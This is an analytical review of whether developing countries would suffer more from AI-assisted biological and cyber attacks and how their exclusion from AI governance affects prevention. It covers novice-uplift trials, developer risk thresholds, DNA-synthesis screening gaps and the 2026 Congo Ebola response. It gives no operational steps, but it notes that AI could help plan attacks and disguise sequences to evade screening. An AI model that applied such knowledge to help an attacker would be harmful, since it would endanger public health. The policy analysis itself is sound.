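# Developing countries' exposure to biological and cyber risks from advanced AI, and the effects of excluding them from its governance

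## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. It can help people with biology and computer security, including people who want to release a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Much of the writing on this danger is about what AI companies and a handful of governments should do to prevent such attacks. A smaller literature is about where the damage would fall and who has a say in preventing it. It focuses on developing countries, the low- and middle-income countries where most of the world's people live.

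That literature contains two main claims. The first is that developing countries would suffer more than rich ones from AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, because their hospitals, networks and public services have less to fall back on. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) makes a broader version of this claim, saying that Africa faces greater exposure to AI's harms, with limited infrastructure and little influence. The second is that keeping developing countries out of AI governance weakens the cooperation that would prevent such attacks. Encode Justice (2025), an advocacy group, argues that including them would leave companies fewer gaps between national rules to exploit and lead more states to regard international agreements as fair.

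Either claim could be true without the other. An attack might badly harm a country that makes no difference to whether cooperation succeeds. Another country might defend itself well and also host data centres that matter a great deal to cooperation.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The harm from an attack depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the harmful event, such as the release of a pathogen or malicious software shutting down a substation. Exposure is the people and systems the event can reach, and vulnerability is how badly it hurts them. When attackers use AI, it mainly raises the hazard by making attacks more frequent or more powerful. A shortage of nurses or engineers, a problem that long predates AI, raises vulnerability.

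A country can face a small hazard and still suffer great harm. *Will AI Resilience Protect Developing Nations?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, suggests the example of a cyberattack on a power grid, where repairs take longer if there are few electrical engineers. Suppose one country suffers ten such attacks in a year and its engineers restore power in four hours each time, for a total of 40 hours without power. A second country suffers only one, but its power company has to fly in a specialist and wait for a part, so the repair takes ten days, or 240 hours. The second country faces a tenth of the hazard but loses power for six times as long. The difference in deaths could be wider still, since a hospital with two days of generator fuel would get through all of the first country's outages but run out of fuel two days into the second's.

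Poor countries can be less exposed to cyberattacks because fewer of their people are online. Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, a paper for an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, cites International Telecommunication Union figures showing that 94 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, against 23 percent in low-income ones. Danish uses the gap to show how few people in poor countries are placed to benefit from AI, but being offline also partly protects them from cyberattacks. A clinic that keeps its records on paper, for example, cannot lose them to a hacker. This protection is limited, because one online control room or payment system can expose millions of people who have never used the internet themselves, and it does not extend to pathogens.

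So the first claim looks stronger for biology than for cyberattacks, at least in the poorest countries. The countries most vulnerable to cyberattacks may be somewhat richer ones, which have moved banking and government records online faster than they have trained people to defend those systems.

### Attacks that start in a country and attacks that reach it

The LessWrong essay raises the possibility that technical literacy in some places is so low that almost nobody there could misuse a powerful model, even though the place would be extremely vulnerable to a cyberattack. Low literacy limits only attackers who live there. A criminal group on another continent can lock a ministry's files without help from anyone in the country, and an outbreak that begins abroad can arrive by plane. A country can also suffer from an attack aimed at a foreign company that its banks depend on.

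The first claim is mostly about attacks that reach a country, while the second depends more on threats that start in one. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) opens with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that global AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". A shared benefit is a weakest-link good when the participant that contributes least sets the level for everyone. If preventing AI-assisted attacks is a weakest-link good, a single state that lets a dangerous project run unsupervised undoes the precautions of all the others, so leaving any state out of governance is risky.

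The most vulnerable countries may not be the weakest links. If low technical skill does make misuse rare, many of them are unlikely places for an attack to begin. Abungu, Malonza and Adan make a narrower claim than the quotation they open with. They argue that certain countries, including India, Singapore and Brazil, could influence whether AI causes a global catastrophe. These countries might host the data centres that train powerful models, or supply the workers whose ratings shape a model's behaviour. Developers there might also take an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and make it more dangerous through further training. Some developing countries have also shaped international rules before, for instance on climate and on patents for medicines.

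Only a limited number of states can use most of these routes. That is a reason to include those states in governance, but a much weaker reason to think that every state's absence is dangerous. Open-weight models are the exception, because a skilled person can download one almost anywhere.

### Three kinds of exclusion

Exclusion can mean that a country has no seat in the bodies that make decisions about AI. A United Nations advisory body, for example, counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. It can also mean that a country lacks information about what a new model can do, what a safety test found, or which software flaw attackers have begun to use. Or it can mean that a country lacks access to protective tools. For example, a developer may offer a powerful model only to vetted organisations for defensive work, and none of the country's banks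 or hospitals may be among them.

Seats, information and access do not always go together. A government may sign every declaration on AI safety and still learn of a critical flaw only when the press reports it. A bank in a country with no seat may be well protected because it buys its software from a well-defended foreign supplier. Information and access bear most directly on the first claim, because they change vulnerability. A hospital that learns of a flaw a month late is open to attack for that month, even if its government has a seat. Seats bear more on the second claim, on the assumption that governments have less reason to enforce rules they had no part in writing. Lack of access could also reduce cooperation if a government came to believe that the rules protect other people's systems and not its own.

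A seat is also of little use to a government that lacks the capacity to use it. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that adding developing countries to a list of signatories is the easy part. They think real inclusion means that these countries can evaluate models, regulate what the state buys, build their own datasets and obtain computing power. Written plans are weak evidence of these abilities. Egypt, for example, has a perfect score for AI policy in the international readiness index that Cai and Guan use, but it ranks 86th in the world for innovation and has about 13 data centres.

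### Why developing countries are not one group

Writers on the subject disagree about which countries they mean. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, count more than 130 countries in the "Global South" and exclude China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore. Cai and Guan refer to more than 150 economies, including Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Those three are rich, so findings about the "Global South" in their report may not apply to low- and middle-income countries.

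Cai and Guan sort countries by what they can do about AI and by what they want from its governance, which gives four types:

- Development-first countries, including most of the African Union, have limited infrastructure and treat AI mainly as a means to better farming, health care and schooling.
- Rule-balancing countries, chiefly in Southeast Asia, have growing digital economies and prefer flexible regional guidelines to strict law.
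- Sovereignty-shaping countries, such as India and Brazil, have the markets or the money to push for rules of their own.
- External-embedding countries, such as the Pacific island states, lack an AI industry and expert regulators, and largely adopt rules that others have written.

The figures below come from their report. The readiness rank is a country's place among 195 countries in an index of how prepared governments are to use AI.

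| Country | Type | AI readiness rank | Internet use | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Sovereignty-shaping | 27 | 65% | 296 |
| Vietnam | Rule-balancing | 45 | 84% | 42 |
| Rwanda | Development-first | 74 | 32% | 3 |
| Fiji | External-embedding | 108 | 75% | no figure |

The label "developing country" covers places as different as India and Fiji. India has a large software industry, a national AI programme worth about $1.25 billion and enough customers to bargain with foreign companies. Fiji has no separate AI strategy and depends heavily on foreign technology. A larger share of Fijians than Indians are online, so by that measure Fiji is more exposed to an attack on online services, and it has far fewer specialists to call on. Fiji might be less exposed in an outbreak, since an island state can close its ports more easily than India can seal its land borders.

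The four types are more useful for understanding diplomacy than for judging danger. Cai and Guan based them on indicators of AI capability and on policy documents. A count of data centres doesn't show how many hospital beds a country has or how quickly a water company fixes a known flaw. Cai and Guan examined only about 22 countries and regions, and they warn that their classifications rest in large part on estimates.

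### Where the argument comes from

Abungu and colleagues published their paper in December 2024 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They start with weaknesses many Southern countries share, such as fragile institutions, reliance on cheap labour and recurring war, and describe six ways such AI could make matters worse. It could wipe out the advantage of cheap labour and leave people poorer. It could also make wars more destructive, help governments repress their citizens, make those citizens easier to manipulate, and deepen the dominance of Western culture. A system whose goals diverge from human values could also cause mass death without anyone intending it.

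The authors give biological and cyber attacks about a paragraph each, both within the part on war. They expect AI to find software flaws automatically and run many operations at once, which would make cyberattacks on critical infrastructure more damaging and harder to trace. They also think AI may give people without training step-by-step directions for designing, building and testing a biological weapon.

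Developing countries are particularly exposed to these dangers because they are so often at war. Africa alone had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Armed groups in poor countries may lack the skill and computers to use such systems, but Abungu and colleagues reply that foreign powers could supply them, as several reportedly supply drones to the factions in Sudan. Smuggling and falling prices could also make the systems easier to get.

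The CIGI paper's argument is about who might attack and how often. The paper barely discusses what happens afterwards in a hospital without spare beds or a power company without repair crews. It mentions poor health in its section on economics, but as a consequence of poverty. It therefore offers little support for the claim that an AI-assisted outbreak would kill more people in developing countries.

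The LessWrong essay comes closer to that claim, by way of a debate about whether societies can adapt to AI instead of restricting it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter article, defines AI resilience as the ability to adapt to the changes that deploying advanced AI brings about. Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, gave the idea a framework. As more developers learn to build powerful models, they argue, controlling which models exist and how they spread becomes less feasible, and it blocks good uses along with bad ones. Society should therefore also work on reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread, by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Some writers go further and favour resilience over restrictions on what companies may release, as in the Knight First Amendment Institute's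 *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

The essay's author accepts the case for resilience but denies that resilience gives companies a "blank cheque" to release what they like. A model that the United States could cope with will also reach countries that cannot. Defending against a cyberattack requires experts who can protect hospitals and transport. Defending against a pathogen requires good sanitation, vaccination, and supply chains that hold up in a quarantine. Both also require trusted institutions. Few of these are purely technical, and the author doubts that most of the developing world can build them by 2030.

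The author considers three shortcuts poorer countries might take to protect themselves and finds none of them convincing. First, some defences might be easy to develop, much as airports everywhere adopted similar security checks after the attacks of September 2001, but the author can think of none that would stop a catastrophic attack. Second, some defences might be hard to invent but easy to copy. Third, governments could buy protection from foreign companies, but they would lose some independence.

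The essay probably gives too little weight to how easily software can be copied. Once someone has written the fix for a flaw, another copy costs almost nothing, and the remaining difficulty is patching, which means installing the fix on every machine that needs it. With vaccines, by contrast, each dose has to be manufactured and injected.

Both texts argue mainly from general vulnerabilities. Neither counts AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks in developing countries or compares their damage with that of similar attacks in rich countries. The essay's author calls its beliefs "tentative" and admits that India, where some adaptation would surely work, is a very different case from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Abungu and colleagues document poverty, war and weak institutions in some detail, then combine this evidence with other researchers' forecasts of what AI will be able to do. These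 weaknesses are real, but it is an inference that they would make AI-assisted attacks more harmful. That inference could fail for cyberattacks in particular if the poorest countries have little online to attack, or if criminals who want money target richer victims.

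## How AI could make a biological attack more likely

AI could increase the biological hazard by making an attack feasible for more people and by helping someone design a pathogen that does more harm than natural ones. This distinction comes from *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South*, a short review by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

According to Transformer's news article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, no AI-enabled biological attack had taken place by February 2026. Successful biological attacks without AI are also extremely rare. Most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and the few who do seldom have the skill and resources to carry out a biological attack. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI will give them the skill.

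### Where AI helps an attacker

An attacker would have to learn about pathogens, make a plan, perhaps design a modified organism, and then do the laboratory work to produce and release it. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, help most with the early stages. Olvera writes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that they can find obscure facts and connect ideas from different sciences faster than a literature search. The later stages require equipment, materials and practical skill, much of which people learn only by doing the work.

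Olvera illustrates the difficulty with a plan of seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of working. The whole plan would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, and Olvera concludes that help with a few steps would leave the overall odds extremely low. That is true of a single attempt, but the relative increase can still be large. If AI raised the odds of two steps to 90 percent, the plan's chance of success would rise from about 0.8 percent to 2.5 percent. One group would still almost certainly fail, but the expected number of successes among a hundred groups would rise from about one to two or three. These figures also assume only one try at each step, while a patient attacker could repeat the steps that failed.

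Biological design tools are a separate kind of AI. They are trained on genetic sequences or molecular structures and produce new sequences instead of advice. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two of them to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that killed their bacterial hosts. These viruses are no danger to people, and the scientists who designed them had a laboratory to build them in. Design tools probably help people with laboratory skills most, whereas chatbots help beginners more.

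Rules aimed at the largest AI models can miss biological design tools, because a fairly small model can be powerful if its developers have good biological data. According to NTI's review, most of the AI strategies that mention biosecurity leave out small, specialised models. NTI also found that fewer than 3 percent of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse.

### Tests of whether AI helps novices

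Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they already had. The uplift is large for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

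The models often did even better without a human. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a 322-question test about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22 percent and novices with AI scored 28 percent. The latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, so the novices were evidently not using the models as well as they could have.

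Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, each with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, though about half came from biological subjects. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a simple laboratory virus.

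Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI reduced people's chances of success. The AI group did better on some parts of the work. For example, 68.8 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

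Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest decrease in the chance of success, no effect and more than a doubling. The researchers had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

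The trial's null result is good evidence against a tenfold uplift for novices but poor evidence against a twofold one. For the main measure, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or raising it from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

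The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and they did not have to obtain materials, join the tasks into one continuous process or release anything. A novice working alone would find all of this harder. But a trained biologist, or a novice with a year to work, might get more out of the same models.

Participants started with models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. How far newer models would change the result depends on why people failed. If they lacked practical skill, better answers might help little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any AI model, which is consistent with that explanation. However, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a think tank, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models.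 They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A more accurate model would remove that obstacle even if users were no more skilled.

Test scores are a poor guide to how much difference AI would make in practice. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, o3 had already outscored 94 percent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, yet it was one of the models that did not clearly improve people's performance in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

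### What developers say about newer models

Most of the evidence about newer models comes from the companies that build them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model has reached it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

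Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It applies CB-1 partly as a precaution, because it says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has reached that threshold. It concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2 because the model rarely has original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others included them in their plans. Novices may therefore still gain less from the newest models than test scores suggest.

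Anthropic ran a defensive exercise that resembles a newer uplift study. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to devise a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease and three did not, yet graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise could not measure the uplift because every team had AI, and the teams produced plans rather than laboratory results. But it suggests that AI can now help trained biologists work, to some extent, in a neighbouring speciality, which the trial with novices could not test.

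Outside experts took part in Anthropic's tests, and other organisations helped to design some of them. But Anthropic ran most of the tests, made the final judgement and reports no independent verdict on either threshold. METR did examine the model, but for its ability to automate AI research. Anthropic also writes the thresholds. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that in 2026 Anthropic reworded CB-2, which had referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording, which refers to replacing a world-leading specialist, sounds harder to meet.

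*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all strengthened their safeguards in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. Being unable to rule out a risk is much weaker evidence than having measured it, and models from that year gave no significant uplift on the trial's main measure. By autumn 2026, Anthropic was taking this precaution with several models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it treated as a CB-1 model and released with the same protections as Claude Opus 5.

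### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies, which can check the orders before filling them. Gammack, who runs one of these companies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier compares each order with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, and then decides whether to fill the order.

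Gammack considers screening largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale. An attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, so protection depends largely on the least careful supplier. AI could also make screening less effective. Databases work best on threats that resemble known ones, and AI may be able to redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function.

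The United States issued stricter rules for buying synthetic DNA on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy it from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening systems that a federal agency has verified, check who their customers are and report orders that raise concern. Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Violators can now lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

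The rules do not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would make every gene synthesis provider screen its orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American DNA manufacturers have signed an open letter in favour of such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

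Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the laboratory, are harder to control because the user doesn't have to order the DNA from anyone. Under the American policy, a new machine may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use. But many older machines are already in laboratories, and the government encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them without requiring it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raises this gap in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*. She also points out that the policy applies only within the United States and leaves open other ways of obtaining a dangerous pathogen.

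The European Commission has included nucleic acid synthesis screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom and New Zealand, which, like the European Union, are rich. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen if they wanted American customers. That would do little about suppliers with no American customers.

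Even advocates of screening do not expect it to cover every supplier soon. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Because up to a fifth of suppliers might still not do so, it also wants to prevent attackers from identifying them.

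### Whether missing national rules raise the danger

NTI reviewed 141 countries in the Global South and found that only 27 percent of them, or about 38 countries, had a national AI strategy. None of those strategies addressed biosecurity. The published summary does not explain how NTI chose the countries or read the strategies. It is also undated, but it recommends that governments use the February 2025 AI Action Summit in France to press their case, so the count is probably from before that summit. Some governments may have written strategies since.

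The review measured what governments had written about AI, which is only loosely related to how well they control dangerous biology. A country without an AI strategy may have strict laws on handling pathogens. Rich countries were not far ahead. NTI found that where their AI strategies mentioned biosecurity, they mostly discussed reporting requirements and plans to assess the risk.

Since an attack can start abroad, a gap in a country's rules adds to the danger only if it makes some step of the attack easier. Such a gap usually doesn't make the early steps easier. Anthropic offers the general public a version of its newest model with filters that block dangerous biological requests, and a national strategy in Malawi or Bolivia would not change what those filters block. It also would not restrict open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones, or biological design tools that anyone can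 download.

When an attacker needs materials, the rules of the country where the supplier operates matter most. A laboratory in a country without screening rules will still face checks if it orders from a supplier that screens everyone. But if a developing country's own companies sell synthetic DNA without checking customers, they could supply attackers abroad as well as at home, which gives other states a good reason to want that country in an agreement on screening. This reason hardly applies to a country with no such companies and few benchtop machines.

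Weak local rules could help an attacker most with laboratory work, because an unsupervised laboratory could provide equipment and practice. American policy treats international research without proper oversight as too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Supervision also varies within countries. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* summarises a discussion of India and the Global South in which speakers described wide differences between institutions in expertise and in how seriously they take compliance. The speakers doubted that a single authority in Delhi could oversee them all.

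But an attacker also needs a well-equipped laboratory, and the poorest countries have few. A large middle-income country with many laboratories and uneven supervision is therefore a more likely place for the work. Weak prevention is not limited to developing countries. Most of the world's countries, 178 in all, score below 50 out of 100 on NTI's measure of systems to prevent deliberate biological events.

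For most developing countries, the biological hazard depends less on their own AI strategies than on what AI companies, DNA suppliers and a few other governments do. NTI therefore urges developing countries to press for regulation where the models are built. They could be victims of an attack even if none is likely to begin on their territory, which is an argument for giving them a say. They have more control over how well they cope with an outbreak. Gronvall, who regards screening as only one tool among many, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would also save lives in a natural pandemic.

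## What an outbreak does where hospitals have little spare capacity

A hospital treats an infection in much the same way whether the pathogen came from a bat, a laboratory accident or an attacker who used AI. There is no known AI-assisted attack, so natural outbreaks are the best evidence of how developing countries would cope with one. COVID-19 allows comparisons between rich and poor countries because it reached nearly all of them. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in spring 2026 shows in more detail where delays and deaths occur in a weak health system.

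In an outbreak, someone first has to notice that people are dying of something unusual and report it. A laboratory then has to identify the pathogen, and health workers have to find people who may be infected, isolate them and treat those who fall ill. Delays in the early steps leave hospitals with more patients. How many of those patients survive depends partly on surge capacity, the number of extra patients a health system can treat when demand rises suddenly.

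### How Congo lost a month

The 2026 outbreak is caused by Bundibugyo virus, one of the rarer types of Ebola, which has no approved vaccine or treatment. By 29 November Congo had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures in Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 was larger.

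The first documented cases in the Ebola outbreak date from 15 April, in Congo's north-eastern province of Ituri, but laboratory confirmation came only on 14 May. Slow reporting caused part of the delay. According to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026), Congo's health minister said people were slow to raise the alarm because they thought the illness was mystical. The Insider's *Неправильные тесты, похоронные ритуалы и нарушения при хранении образцов задержали выявление Эболы* reports that a former mayor of Mongbwalu, a mining town, told Reuters that 60 to 80 people had died there before local officials raised the alarm.

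The laboratory in Bunia, the provincial capital, tested its first samples on 30 April, according to WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). It used GeneXpert, an automated machine that detects the genetic material of a particular virus. The cartridges were for the Zaire type of Ebola, which is more common in Congo, so every sample came back negative. Staff had no equipment for identifying other types. They set the negative samples aside instead of sending them to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away.

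When officials did send samples to Kinshasa, the first two to be sequenced took seven to eleven days to arrive. The Insider reports that samples arrived at 17°C instead of the required 4°C, and in amounts too small for full testing. The national laboratory still found the virus in eight of thirteen samples.

If cases double every two weeks, responders who start four weeks late face four times as many patients.

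Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus for nearly twenty years, and tests for it existed. Nuzzo (2026) argues in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* that Congo lacked a system for getting those tests to the right place in time. She adds that if the world struggles to do this for a known virus, it is unlikely to do better with a new one. She recommends tests that recognise whole families of viruses, and regional laboratories that can sequence a pathogen's full genome.

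Nuzzo's argument also applies to an engineered pathogen. If an attacker altered a virus enough, a test designed for the natural version might miss it, just as GeneXpert missed Bundibugyo. That could happen in a rich country too, but a doctor there who distrusted a negative result could probably get a second test within a day or two, while in Ituri it took weeks.

Extra testing equipment was hard to get quickly. By June, health workers were using a simpler machine called RADI-One, which can detect Bundibugyo and works in small clinics. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, was working to have 50 in place by the end of the month, but its manufacturer is a small South Korean company with few to sell. By mid-November, the number of laboratories able to test for the virus had grown from two to more than two dozen, according to a joint statement by international agencies in allAfrica's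 *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

### Finding and isolating patients

Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is sick with it or has died from it. Health workers therefore list everyone a patient has been in contact with and check on them for 21 days, so that they can isolate anyone who falls ill. By mid-November, they were following 81.6 percent of the contacts they had identified in Congo, according to The Rio Times' *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026). But the head of Africa CDC said that more than 80 percent of new cases were in people who had never been on a contact list.

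Congo no longer seemed to be short of Ebola beds overall, with close to 2,000 in 104 treatment and transit centres and 1,743 patients in isolation. Yet of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November, 452 happened outside treatment centres, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Occupancy was low in Bunia, but its empty beds were no help to people dying at home in villages that health workers could not reach.

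Fighting is a large part of the problem. Attackers had struck health care more than 80 times since the outbreak began, and health workers lost track of more than 1,000 contacts after an attack on one town. People also caught the virus in clinics that lacked supplies, according to Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity. Báo Gia Lai's *Dịch Ebola tại Congo diễn biến nghiêm trọng* (2026) reports that some health workers went on strike because their pay was late, which interrupted both screening and treatment.

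Other African countries contained the same virus, though none has anything like the hospital capacity of Germany or the United States. A developing country can stop an outbreak with few hospital beds if it finds the first patients quickly. Uganda had 20 cases and two deaths, and its outbreak was over by July. Kenya had nine cases and two deaths. Nigeria had one case, a woman who had flown to Abuja, and all 62 of her contacts completed their quarantine. Kenya and Nigeria had the advantage of knowing by October which virus to look for, and their health workers did not have to trace contacts through a war zone, as those in eastern Congo did.

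### Beds, oxygen and staff

*The African Critical Illness Outcomes Study (ACIOS)* (Baker, Scribante and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that Africa has fewer than one intensive care bed per 100,000 people, compared with 34 in the United States and 29 in Germany. A country of ten million people would have fewer than 100 such beds at the African rate and 3,400 at the American rate. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.2 hospital beds per 1,000 people, about half the average for low- and middle-income countries, according to *Clinical progression and outcomes of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in humanitarian settings*.

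Bed counts probably understate the shortage, because many patients already in hospital do not get basic treatment. In late 2023, Baker and colleagues had doctors examine every adult inpatient they could on a single day in each of 180 hospitals in 22 African countries and territories. Of nearly 20,000 patients, 12.5 percent were critically ill, meaning their breathing, circulation or consciousness was severely impaired. Of the critically ill, one in five died within a week and more than two thirds were on general wards. Fewer than half of those whose breathing was failing were getting oxygen.

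There was no major epidemic on these days, and the hospitals were probably better than average, since about two thirds of the patients were in university, central or national hospitals. Only 13 of the 173 hospitals that reported on their resources had all 67 items on a list of those needed for essential emergency care. Seventy percent said they always had the necessary staff, but only 18 percent always had the necessary disposable supplies. Earlier research cited by Baker and colleagues found that 89 percent of adults in Malawi with low blood oxygen were not given oxygen.

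Hospitals in both rich and poor countries treat many critically ill people outside intensive care. *Hospital burden of critical illness across global settings* examined patients in Malawi, Sri Lanka and Sweden and found that 96 percent of the critically ill were on general wards. A hospital could therefore add a good deal of surge capacity without building an intensive care unit, by ensuring that its general wards have oxygen, fluids and trained staff.

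### How many lives spare beds would save

A simple calculation shows when extra beds help most. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real outbreak. Suppose that D patients need critical care at the same time and a region has B beds for them. Of the patients who get a bed, 40 percent die, and of those who don't, 90 percent die:

deaths = 0.4 × min(D, B) + 0.9 × max(0, D − B)

The first term counts deaths among patients with a bed, and the second counts deaths among patients without one. The table compares a region with 5 beds to one with 100.

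| Patients needing care at once | Deaths with 5 beds | Deaths with 100 beds | Share of deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0% |
| 80 | 69.5 | 32 | 54% |
| 500 | 447.5 | 400 | 11% |

With four patients, both regions have enough beds. With 80, the better-equipped region can treat everyone, and fewer than half as many people die there as in the other region. With 500, its extra beds save 47.5 lives, compared with 37.5 when there were 80 patients, but the beds fill quickly and 400 people there still die. Spare beds therefore make the biggest proportional difference in medium-sized outbreaks.

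In a very large outbreak, preventing infections does more good than adding beds. If early detection or a vaccine halved the number of patients from 500 to 250, deaths in the region with 5 beds would fall from 447.5 to 222.5. That would save 225 lives, nearly five times as many as 95 extra beds would. Slowing an outbreak also helps, even if just as many people eventually fall ill, because several patients can use the same bed one after another.

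Whether developing countries would suffer more from an AI-assisted attack depends partly on the size of the outbreak. A moderately large one could overwhelm hospitals in Malawi while German ones coped. A catastrophic one would overwhelm hospitals in both countries, so Germany's additional beds would give it less of an advantage. Germany would still do better if it detected the outbreak sooner or got vaccines first.

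The calculation leaves out oxygen and nurses, and a bed that lacks either will not bring the death rate down to 40 percent. Planners also don't know how many patients to expect. In June 2026, American health officials projected that the Ebola outbreak could reach 20,000 cases by August, but WHO had counted only 5,794 confirmed cases by 26 August.

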